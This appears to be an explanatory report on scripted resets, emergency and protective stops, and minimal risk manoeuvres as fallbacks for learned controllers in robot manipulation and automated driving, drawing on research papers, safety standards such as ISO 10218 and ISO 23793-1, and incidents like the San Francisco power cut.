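# Scripted resets and emergency stops as fallbacks for learned controllers in robot manipulation and automated driving

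## Learned controllers and the fixed behaviours behind them

A learned controller is a program that controls a machine and that engineers train, on recorded data or by trial and error, instead of writing its rules themselves. Learned controllers now run robot arms and, combined with conventional software, driverless taxis. Because nobody can list in advance everything such a program will do, the machine usually also has a much simpler fallback behaviour, which engineers wrote beforehand and which does not learn. For example, a robot arm retracts or freezes, and a car brakes or pulls over. People who build and regulate these machines disagree about how far the fallback makes the learned controller safe to deploy.

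In one task from *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm carries a carrot to a bowl, and the carrot slips out of the gripper on the way. A vision-language model compares the current camera image with one from the start of the task and reports a failure. The software then suspends the learned controller and runs a script that moves the arm back to a preset observation pose, locates the carrot, grasps it, lifts it, and checks the width of the gripper's opening to confirm that it is holding something. If the gripper still holds the carrot when the arm gets near the bowl, the learned controller resumes. A simpler script would retract the arm to its home position and leave the carrot on the table. Even that may be better than letting the learned controller continue. When Wang and colleagues displaced a grasped object by 12 centimetres in simulation and left the learned controller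 running, it completed the task in 26 of 200 attempts.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis met junctions where the traffic lights were dark. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation before the car proceeds. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirmation requests spiked, creating a backlog, and late replies added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped short of the junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it, and drivers swerved around them.

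### Four parts and a set of states

The arm and the taxi have the same three components. A learned controller does the ordinary work. A monitor determines when to transfer control, checking for signs that the ordinary work can't safely continue. When it detects them, a recovery policy takes control and leaves the machine in an end state, with the arm at home and its gripper empty, or the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The transfer from the learned controller to the recovery policy is the handover, and the transfer back, if there is one, is the return handover.

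Much of this is older than today's learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes Simplex, a design that engineers first proposed for trying out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Simplex does not treat the end state as a separate component, but this report names it separately because two machines can run the same stopping routine correctly and end up in very different amounts of danger.

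The usual recovery policies for robot arms are a scripted reset, which returns the robot to a known starting state, and a stop, which machinery standards divide into several categories. For automated vehicles, recovery ends in a stable, stopped condition called the minimal risk condition.

No recovery policy works from everywhere. The states from which it reaches its end state without causing harm are its recoverable set. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give the no-harm part of this an exact form. Let $B$ be the set of harmful states, $S$ the recovery policy, and $D(q,S)$ the state that follows $q$ after one time step under $S$. A set of states $R$ is recoverable if

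$$R \cap B = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad D(q,S) \in R \ \text{ for every } q \in R.$$

So no state in $R$ is harmful, and a machine that starts in $R$ stays there while the recovery policy has control. This rules out harm during that time, but if the fallback has a definite end state, one has to show separately that the machine reaches it.

For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If a wall stands 30 metres ahead, the car is inside the recoverable set of its brakes. At 10 metres, the car has not yet hit anything, but it is already outside the set, and handing control to the brakes can no longer prevent a collision.

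### How engineers train these controllers

Most current robot controllers begin with imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times while a computer records the observations $o_t$ and the commands $a_t$. In behavioural cloning, the standard form of imitation, training adjusts the controller $\pi$ to maximise the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ over the recordings, which makes the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible given the observations (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*). Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The controller acts, a reward signal scores the result, and training raises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less (*RL²-VLA*, 2026). The reward can be very simple. To train a controller to retry a failed grasp, Peng, Liao and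 colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, gave a reward of 1 if the object stayed in the gripper during a test lift and 0 if it didn't.

Controllers trained by imitation learn mostly from recordings of successes, so they get little training on what to do after a failure. Peng and colleagues suggest that, because the arm's position in a successful recording is a good indication of how far the task has progressed, a controller may come to rely on that position and ignore whether the gripper holds anything. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) records a case consistent with this, in which the arm misses a black bowl, then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. Controllers sometimes recover unaided, but not often. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested four controllers on a small arm. The best recovered from about 31% of its recoverable failures, and the worst from about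 3%.

The controllers in that comparison include several vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA maps camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the carrot in the bowl") to motions. According to *ActionCache* (2026), most consist of a vision-language model and an "action head", a smaller network that turns the model's internal representation into motor commands. VLAs can be very large, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion parameters.

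Some action heads produce commands one symbol at a time, the way a language model produces text. Others, called diffusion policies, start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a smooth sequence of actions. ScaleVLA uses a closely related method called flow matching. During training, its developers mix a demonstrated sequence $A$ with noise $\epsilon$, giving $(1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the action head learns the direction $A - \epsilon$ from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the head starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in four steps. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same picture and instruction can produce different motions.

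A learned controller usually outputs an action chunk, a series of commands computed from a single observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the controller computes another, and new camera images don't affect the commands during that time. Lazzati and colleagues call the observation "stale" for this reason. They also found that chunking makes controllers better at their tasks, and nearly every large robot controller uses it. Its drawback for safety is that the robot can't respond to new information until the next chunk. ScaleVLA predicts chunks of 16 commands on one standard set of simulated tasks. At 20 commands a second, a robot that executed such a chunk in full would move for 0.8 seconds on old information. A monitor that runs only between chunks also can't detect changes while the robot is executing one.

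### Why nobody can simply verify them

Verifying a controller means showing that it meets a written requirement on every input it may receive. This is difficult for a VLA, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images. The requirement is also hard to write precisely. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings. An instruction such as "Make me a sandwich" is much harder to express as a formula.

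Another concern is how a learned controller behaves away from its training data. Good benchmark results show how it behaves in conditions like the benchmark's, but Zheng and colleagues stress that they don't establish how the whole machine behaves, or whether it fails safely, when conditions change. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, describes long tasks in which every step looks competent but a small early mistake goes unnoticed until the arm touches something much later.

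Proof is still possible for some neural networks. Researchers have verified safety properties of an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning, analysing the network together with a mathematical model of the car. The result holds for the stated range of inputs and that car model. For general-purpose models, Zheng and colleagues call full verification "technically remote". This difficulty is a large part of why fallbacks are appealing, since a braking routine is short enough to analyse.

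### What can go wrong with a fallback

A fixed fallback helps only if the monitor acts in time, the recovery policy works from the state in which it takes over, and the end state is safe. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Monitors can trigger recovery too late or not at all. The one in *RESETTLE* (2026) triggers it when several actions sampled from the same controller disagree, on the assumption that disagreement signals trouble. In some failed runs, the sampled actions stayed consistent while the arm grasped the wrong object or set the butter down outside the basket. In another run, the arm lost an object and recovery began only after the arm had moved on, too late to fix the loss before the run ended. A late handover can also make harm unavoidable. Miller and colleagues show that a monitor that checks only whether the machine is about to enter a harmful state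 can first let it leave the set of states from which it can recover. Because of inertia and delay, the recovery policy then cannot prevent harm, whatever it does.

Even a prompt handover may call the wrong routine for the situation. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) uses a scripted command to return the arm to a predefined home configuration, and the command's documentation warns against calling it while the arm is carrying an object. The same scripted motion can affect the surroundings differently when the gripper is full. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible retreat, which moves the arm back to a recent pose that a predictor had rated as low-risk. They note that irreversible changes to the scene remain after the arm retreats.

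A fallback routine can work as designed and still leave a vehicle in a dangerous place. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) that more than 100 robotaxis halted in the city that spring after what police called a system malfunction. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. A halt beside a kerb would only have inconvenienced them. Police reported no injuries.

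### Four views of what a fallback is worth

Engineers who use formal proof want to verify the fallback and the switch, and leave the learned controller unverified. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be arbitrarily capable and opaque, provided that a verified monitor can transfer control of the machine to a verified safe controller. The argument depends on the recoverable set and on the monitor's ability to detect when the machine is about to leave it.

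Critics of stopping as a universal fallback object to the state it leaves the machine in. Lou and colleagues argue that an arm that only stops will often get stuck with its task unfinished, and that safety therefore requires a way back to a good configuration. Stanford CIS (the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School) observed that some of the stopped taxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve for a system that treats each car as independent.

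A growing number of roboticists want to train the recovery behaviour as well. *FLARE* (2026) gives the robot learned reset skills and an online monitor that chooses between a retry and a reset. Peng and colleagues train a separate retry controller and report that their full system raised one VLA's success rate from 69.2% to 87.6% on simulated suction-gripper tasks. Their system still uses a hand-set threshold on the measured force, rather than a learned monitor, to decide when to switch controllers.

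Operators of large fleets tend to cite the record of the whole machine, without separating out its components. Waymo ended its account of the power cut by citing more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. Regulators can also hold an operator's record against it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 California regulators banned the company's cars from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a robotaxi tried to drive past a rolling police road block when it should have held back.

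## Scripted resets and stops on robot arms

A robot arm with a learned controller may have several fixed recovery policies at once. Between practice attempts, a script puts the arm and the objects back in their starting positions. During ordinary work, another script may retract the arm, return it to its home position and let the learned controller try again, or drive the joints to a stored position and leave them there. Two kinds of stop take priority over all of these: a protective stop, triggered by a sensor when a person comes too close, and an emergency stop, triggered when someone presses a button.

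### Resets between attempts

A robot that learns by trial and error has to attempt the same task many times, and someone or something has to put the objects back after each attempt. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave this job to coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software. In one of their tasks, a two-armed robot pushes a graphics card into a thin socket on a motherboard. The agents' reset script then has to get the card out again:

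1. A segmentation model, which outlines named objects in a camera image, finds the motherboard and the socket.
2. The software fits a three-dimensional box around the card to work out where it is.
3. The gripper closes on the card, and the script reads the gripper's torque to check the hold.
4. The robot pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position along a path planned to avoid collisions.

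The script also checks for failures along the way and retries. People assessed the agents' early scripts, and the agents revised them. Xiao and colleagues then froze the scripts, so the agents training the controller could call them but not change them. The same software sets hard limits on where and how the robot may move. If the learned controller exceeds one, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins.

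These resets are fixed recovery policies even though an AI wrote them, because they don't learn while the robot works. But they are much harder to analyse than a braking routine because they rely on a segmentation model, which is a neural network. If the model misidentifies another slot as the socket, the script will carry out its remaining steps correctly but at the wrong location. Proving the reset safe would therefore require proving something about the network too.

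The resets worked well for speeding up training. With one robot, the agents took more than an hour and a half to produce a near-perfect controller for inserting pins into small holes, and with eight robots practising in parallel they took about 40 minutes. Success rates reached 99%, with up to eight retries allowed per task. For tasks with difficult contact, the reset also puts the robot at the start of the hardest step, such as just before a pin goes in. This concentrates practice on that step, but in actual use something else has to get the robot there first.

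### Going home and trying again

The script for sending an arm home is usually short. It cancels what remains of the learned controller's current action chunk and moves each joint from its present angle to a stored one. If $q_0$ is the list of present joint angles and $q_h$ the stored list, the arm can follow

$$q(t) = q_0 + s(t)\,(q_h - q_0),$$

where $s(t)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This requires no camera and no model of the scene, so the same starting position always gives the same motion. For the same reason, the arm doesn't avoid anything. A straight line between two sets of joint angles is usually a curve in space, and the elbow can sweep through a shelf that the hand never went near. A more careful script retracts the hand first, along the way it came in. If the robot is to retry, the script then checks the scene and returns control to the learned controller, as in the carrot task.

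Some learned controllers can't work unless a script returns the arm to its home position between attempts. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a cheap six-motor arm and trained two controllers for it from demonstrations. One places a cube in a tray and the other puts it back on the table, so each resets the scene for the other. The placing controller succeeded the first time it ran alone, but failed all five times when the two alternated. Every demonstration had started from the home position, while each attempt in the loop started wherever the last one had ended. They added a five-second return to the home position between attempts, and this kind of failure disappeared.

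So the return home helped make the controller work, and a success rate measured with that step doesn't apply if it is removed. The rate may also not apply when the learned controller resumes after a stop, because an arm halted halfway through a task may be in a position that no demonstration started from.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

In machinery standards, an emergency stop is one that a person starts, normally with a button on the hand-held control panel or close to the robot. A protective stop starts automatically when a safety device detects a hazard. In an example from ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a page from an ABB manual, a presence sensor that detects someone starts the stop by sending a signal to a dedicated safety input on the robot controller.

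NIST, the US standards agency, built a more elaborate version. Laser scanners track people near the robot, while software reads the position and velocity of the robot's joints. From these, the software calculates the distance between the person and the robot, how fast they are approaching each other, and the time until contact. It can stop the robot in the middle of a program and later restart it, so it also handles the return handover. On arms from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Robotics, a person can resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, if the owner has enabled the feature and the tip of the arm is inside a designated zone, according to the company's *Safety-rated Stop Function*.

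An emergency-stop button doesn't have to be as reliable as a sensor that triggers a protective stop. Standards grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and a later letter means a lower permitted probability of dangerous failure. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets default levels of c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. The lower level for the emergency stop makes sense because a button helps only if someone notices the danger, decides to act and reaches it in time. ABB and Doosan tell their customers to treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not a substitute for safeguards.

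Both stops bypass the learned controller, so the arm stops regardless of what the controller was trying to do or how sure it was. That makes these stops the most dependable fallback on an arm, but only for the hazards that trigger them. Mistakes in the task itself need a separate monitor. A scanner detects a person who walks up to the robot, but not that the arm is about to pour water over a laptop, and a person at the far end of the room may not notice that until it is too late.

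### Three ways of stopping

What triggers a stop and how the arm then stops are separate choices. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes this as an uncontrolled stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as possible and the arm can leave its programmed path.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the arm to a halt along its path and cuts the power once the arm is still.
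- **Category 2** is also a controlled halt along the path, but, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains, the motors still have power afterwards. The safety system then monitors the arm to check that it stays still.

Engineers who want to prove a fallback safe prefer the arm to stay on its path, because they can check that path for collisions in advance. But a controlled halt depends on working motors and electronics. Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of its control system has a fault. After a fault, a controlled halt might rely on the component that failed. Doosan's emergency button instead brings the arm to a controlled halt by default before cutting the power.

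Frequent power cuts can also damage the robot. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 can wear the joint brakes and shorten the robot's life, and advises customers to use it only when they have to. Someone must also restart the arm after a category 0 or 1 stop. If a monitor triggers the fallback many times a day, whether or not anything is wrong, category 2 is the only practical choice of the three.

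The stop category matters even more when the arm is holding something. If the arm is carrying an open pan of hot oil, a category 2 stop slows it down along its path while it keeps hold of the pan. In a category 0 stop, the arm may jerk to a halt off the path and spill the oil, even if the gripper holds on. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps its grip without electricity, but a suction cup loses its hold soon after its pump stops. Engineers therefore have to check the effects of a power cut on the arm and the tool separately.

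ISO 10218 has clauses on holding position and on loss of power. An annex in the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), links these clauses to the European legal requirements on power failure and uncontrolled movement. In a conventional factory cell, engineers can work through these cases because they know what the robot will carry. A robot with a learned controller that follows spoken or written instructions may pick up a sponge and then a knife, and a stop that is harmless with the sponge can be dangerous with the knife.

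### How far the arm travels before it stops

In February 2025, ISO published the first major revision of ISO 10218 since 2011. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) writes that the new edition requires a robot to have more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required just a few. She is responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots and has long worked on robot safety standards. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops (ISO, 2025). It also has clauses on limiting stopping time and stopping distance, and a binding annex on how to measure both.

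These measurements matter because a person keeps walking while the arm brakes. Let $v_h$ be the person's speed, $v_r$ the speed of the arm towards them, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ the time the arm takes to stop, and $d_s$ the distance it travels while stopping. Leaving aside allowances for sensor error and outstretched hands, the system must begin to react while the person is still at least

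$$D = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + d_s$$

away. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 1.1 metres. If the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop, the distance grows to about 1.9 metres. In Part 2, which covers the complete installation, ISO (2025) devotes another binding annex to this separation distance.

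An arm's stopping distance varies with how far it reaches out, how fast it moves and how much it carries. Hyundai Robotics' *Stopping distance and time* lists three settings for each, which makes 27 combinations per stop category. According to a note on the ABB figures in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping distances and times*, category 0 is not necessarily the worst case, since the result depends on load, speed, application and wear. An engineer who assumes that one category is always slower to stop could therefore get the safe distance wrong. The distance can also be longer when several joints move at once.

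A stopping-distance limit suits learned controllers well because the safety system can enforce it without predicting what the controller will do next. The system keeps the arm slow enough that a stop begun at any moment will end within a set distance. The brakes can then prevent a collision, provided that nothing comes closer than that distance unnoticed. The calculation assumes a known load, so the arm may travel further than the limit allows if the controller picks up a full toolbox while the settings describe an empty gripper.

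The standard also covers only workplaces that exclude the public. It leaves out household robots, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of mounting an arm on a moving platform. These exclusions include many of the places where developers hope to use learned controllers.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A fixed arm stays up after a stop in any of the three categories. In categories 0 and 1, its joint brakes hold it once the power is off, and in category 2, its motors, which still have power, hold it. A humanoid, however, has to keep moving its joints to stay balanced. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

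A humanoid robot that loses power can be modelled roughly as a rigid pole with its weight concentrated 1 metre above the ankles. While the lean is small, it grows as $\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$, where $\theta_0$ is the initial lean, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ the height of the weight. In this model, a robot that is 2 degrees off vertical when the power goes off will be leaning at about 30 degrees 1.1 seconds later. A real humanoid can also fold at the knees and hips. It could hit anyone standing next to it as it falls, perhaps the person who pressed the button.

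A Category 1 stop only delays the fall, unless the robot uses the time before the power cut to sit or kneel. A Category 2 stop lets the robot stand still only while its balance controller keeps working. If that controller is also learned, the emergency stop depends on the kind of component it was meant to protect people from. A Category 2 stop also can't help when the balance controller caused the fault that made someone press the button.

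Existing standards don't resolve this. In the proposal for the new standard, BSI, the British standards body, noted that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots. ISO listed the new text as a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee stage, where national bodies comment on it, but it was still well short of publication. The finished standard will cover only industrial workplaces, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes.

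There is already a legal dispute over a humanoid's emergency stop. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the general-purpose humanoid developer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. DDG, a law firm, writes that he had recommended maintaining a certified emergency-stop system. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also alleges that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop, that employees stood close to the robots without reliable stop controls, and that a malfunctioning robot punched a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee.

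Figure denies the allegations. According to KMJournal, the company told CNBC that it dismissed him for poor performance. The complaint is therefore evidence of a dispute, not of what the robots did. To certify the emergency-stop button, a company would first have to decide what a two-legged robot should do when someone presses it. The standard that would help with that decision isn't finished.

### What a reset doesn't restore

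A scripted reset returns the arm's joints to known angles, but it does not generally restore the rest of the scene. Let $q$ be the arm's joint angles and $w$ the state of everything else. The script takes the system from $(q, w)$ to $(q_h, w')$, where $q_h$ is the home position and $w'$ is the state of the scene when the arm reaches it. If the arm dropped and broke a glass before the reset, the glass is still broken afterwards. The reset can also break a glass itself, if the script opens the gripper while the arm is holding the glass over the edge of the table.

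ENPIRE's scripts also move the objects, but they can only reverse changes that the robot is able to undo. They can return a card to its parking position but can't straighten a bent connector. Kim and colleagues count this kind of outcome as a safety failure, even if nobody gets hurt and nothing collides, because their definition of safety includes preventing task states from which the robot can't recover. By that definition, a safety failure can occur even when the arm returns home correctly.

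In the theory of reinforcement learning, a reset usually means something much stronger. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives it an exact form. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task, in which the robot is in some state $S_t$ at each step, takes an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_t$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Dai calls such a process reset-equipped if it has an initial state $s_i$ and a special action RESET for which

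$$\mathbb{P}[S_{t+1} = s_i \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = \text{RESET}] = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}[R_t = 0 \mid A_t = \text{RESET}] = 1$$

for every state $s$ and every time $t$. From anywhere at all, one action leads back to the start with certainty, and the robot earns nothing for that step. Applied to the kitchen, RESET would return the arm, sweep the floor and replace the glass. A simulator can do this by reloading the scene. In a laboratory, a person does it with a broom and a box of spare glasses.

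Dai doesn't treat every irreversible change as a mistake. For example, stirring cream into coffee is irreversible, but it's what the person who ordered the coffee wanted. By Dai's definition, an environment is irrecoverable only if the best achievable long-run average reward is lower from some states than from others. Breaking the glass matters because the robot can no longer do the job that required it.

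### Training with resets, working without them

While developing a controller, engineers replace worn parts and clear the workspace, which in effect undoes the robot's mistakes. Dai assumes that no resets are available once the controller is in use. Training that does not penalize resets can therefore produce a controller that relies on them.

Suppose a robot can put away a glass carefully in 10 seconds and never break one, or quickly in 5 seconds and break one in ten. During training, a reset after each breakage takes another 5 seconds. The quick method then puts away nearly 10 glasses a minute on average and the careful one only 6, so training for output favours the quick method. If there is no reset and the first breakage ends the work, because there is glass all over the shelf, the quick robot puts away 9 glasses on average before it stops for good, while the careful robot can keep working.

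To avoid this, Dai restricts the problem to tasks in which the availability of resets doesn't raise the best long-run average reward from the initial state. The ideal controller for such a task never needs a reset, so a training method can be judged by how few resets it uses during learning. Dai counts these separately from the ordinary reward. In a small simulated test, an algorithm given the effect of RESET in advance earned more reward and used fewer resets than standard algorithms that had to learn it. The restriction is demanding, however. The glass robot doesn't satisfy it as described, and the engineers would first have to add a penalty for broken glasses.

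Telrandhe and Sharma's placing controller had a milder version of the same problem, since it depended on a return to the home position that nobody had thought of as part of its task. That was easy to fix because the arm could perform the missing reset itself, whereas an arm cannot restore the broken glass.

### What each attempt costs

Real resets also take time. Telrandhe and Sharma logged how long each attempt took, when a person had to step in, and how far the joints moved, which they used as a stand-in for wear. They compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. Under the first, the arm kept trying as long as the cube was on the table or in the tray, and otherwise called for help. Under the second, it also called for help after two failures in a row.

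| | Keep trying | Call for help after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 79% | 66% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

Under both rules, the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning home and checking the result, which every attempt required whether or not it succeeded. Failed attempts took a further 20% of the time under the simpler rule and 26% under the other, and a published success rate does not measure any of this time.

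Calling for help sooner did not save any robot time. With only five sessions, the difference in success rates could easily be chance. The limit may have been of little use because one failed placing attempt did not make the next more likely to fail. Attempts made straight after a failure succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as placing attempts overall. When failures are independent like this, there is no reason to stop after two, but there is when they have a lasting cause. In an earlier session, the arm twice tried to pick the cube out of the tray and hovered a centimetre or two above it. The rule it was following would have repeated that attempt indefinitely, at 48 seconds a time. A retry limit that suits one kind of failure therefore wastes time on the other, and engineers can't choose it well without a record of how the particular controller fails.

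Under the stricter rule, human time averaged 10.4 seconds per success. Of that, 7.1 seconds went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, an average that includes one repair of 130 seconds. The arm could return to its home position after each of these accidents, but a person had to move the cube. The limit added only 0.8 seconds, from calls that a person wouldn't otherwise have had to answer.

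## How automated vehicles stop themselves

Unlike a robot arm bolted to a bench, a car can stop almost anywhere on its route, including the middle lane of a motorway, while other traffic keeps moving around it. Its fallback must therefore determine where the car stops as well as how hard it brakes. People use "emergency stop" for at least four manoeuvres, which differ in both respects.

### Four kinds of stop

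In the table below, the automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that engineers designed it for.

| | What triggers it | What carries it out | Where the vehicle ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | An imminent collision | A separate safety system, or the automated driving system | In its path, ideally short of the obstacle |
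| Minimal risk manoeuvre | A fault, an exit from the ODD, or a driver who doesn't take over when asked | The automated driving system | In its lane, on the shoulder or parked |
| Stop for remote help | A situation that the software can't resolve alone | The automated driving system, working normally | Wherever it met the problem |
| Requested stop | A passenger, a remote worker or a police officer | Usually the automated driving system | At the kerb, or in its path if the request is urgent |

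Automatic emergency braking responds to hazards on the road and can activate when the car itself is working properly. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 a driver supervises constantly, at Level 3 the system drives but may prompt a person to take over, and at Level 4 it needs no human driver within its operational design domain (ODD). *J3016* excludes emergency braking from these levels because it intervenes only briefly. From Level 3 up, though, the automated system's job includes avoiding crashes.

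Braking hard for no reason is dangerous too, because the car behind may not stop in time. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give an illustrative target of at most one false activation at high speed per 10,000 hours. By their rule of thumb, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a false activation. A system that averaged one false activation per 10,000 hours would still have a chance of $e^{-3}$, about 5%, of getting through 30,000 hours without one.

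A stop for remote help can look like a breakdown to other drivers, but the Waymo cars that waited for confirmation at San Francisco's dark traffic lights were in working order. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) treats a temporary stop within the operational design domain (ODD) as part of normal driving, so the car can set off again by itself. Once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, however, the system can't return to normal driving automatically, even if the stopped car looks the same from outside.

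The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes a car that meets a blocked road with no usable shoulder. It advises stopping in the lane and waiting until the obstruction clears or the fleet operator deals with it, and counts this as a fallback. How long the car waits may depend on someone working remotely. AVSC, an industry safety consortium, published guidance in August 2026 on training remote assistants, which covers their qualifications, refresher courses, screen design and well-being.

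When a passenger presses a stop button because of a fire in the cabin or a threat from another passenger, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium doesn't count the stop as a fallback, because nothing in the driving system has failed. A remote worker's command is similar, but it needs a working data link. A police officer's signal is harder to handle because it reaches the car through its cameras and microphones. The software has to recognise the officer and work out where the officer wants the car to go, which is part of ordinary driving and can't be reduced to a fixed routine.

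### What counts as a minimal risk condition

In J3016, SAE International defines the minimal risk condition (MRC) as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle after a fallback, to make a crash less likely "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that gets the vehicle there. The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO/SAE began revising the standard's international counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), in August 2023.

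Despite the name, an MRC need not be the condition with the least risk. In January 2020, BSI's vocabulary described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, BSI had changed this to a stop that reduces the risk, and its *Minimal risk condition* (2023) keeps that weaker wording. UN Regulation No. 185 uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, stresses that an MRC isn't inherently safe, because the remaining risk may be unacceptable. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium pointed out that the SAE definition contains no test of whether a particular stopping place is good enough.

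At Level 3, the system prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) by themselves, but only when there is a clear shoulder beside the car. A Level 4 system must be able to reach an MRC by itself whenever necessary, because there may be nobody on board who can drive.

A severe enough fault can disable the automated driving system along with its MRM. The consortium's examples include a cyberattack with no known countermeasure, an exhausted backup battery, and a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. In such cases, a function of the vehicle itself can bring it to a controlled stop in its path, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy. Engineers have to test this stop separately because the MRM software won't be running.

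### Straight ahead, in lane or onto the shoulder

ISO 23793-1, published in July 2024, covers minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) for cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder, and sets detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres.

In a straight stop, or type 1, the system controls the braking but doesn't steer to follow the lane. It can therefore work without lane markings, although the standard still sets requirements for detecting what is around the car and keeping it stable. On a bend, a straight stop can take the car out of its lane. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 78 metres to stop. If it goes straight on where the road curves with a radius of 600 metres, it ends up about 5 metres to the side of its original path along the lane. A motorway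 lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so the car ends up completely outside its lane, either towards the barrier or in the next lane.

An in-lane stop, or type 2, adds steering. The system has to keep locating the lane until the car is stationary, and the standard limits how far the car may stray sideways. ISO defines the edge of a lane by its visible marking. Where there is none, the system may use other features, such as crash barriers, magnetic markers or the car's position on a digital map. An in-lane stop therefore needs working steering and at least one reliable way to find the lane, but the fault that triggered the stop may have disabled either.

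A stop on the shoulder also requires a lane change. The system has to find the shoulder, check that it is clear, and find a gap in any traffic on the way. Of the three stops, this one has the best end state but depends most on the sensors.

As a general rule in the standard, an MRM should stop the car as safely as possible rather than as quickly as possible, so sudden hard braking is not the aim. The car may break traffic rules, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. The system may also switch from one type of stop to another during the manoeuvre.

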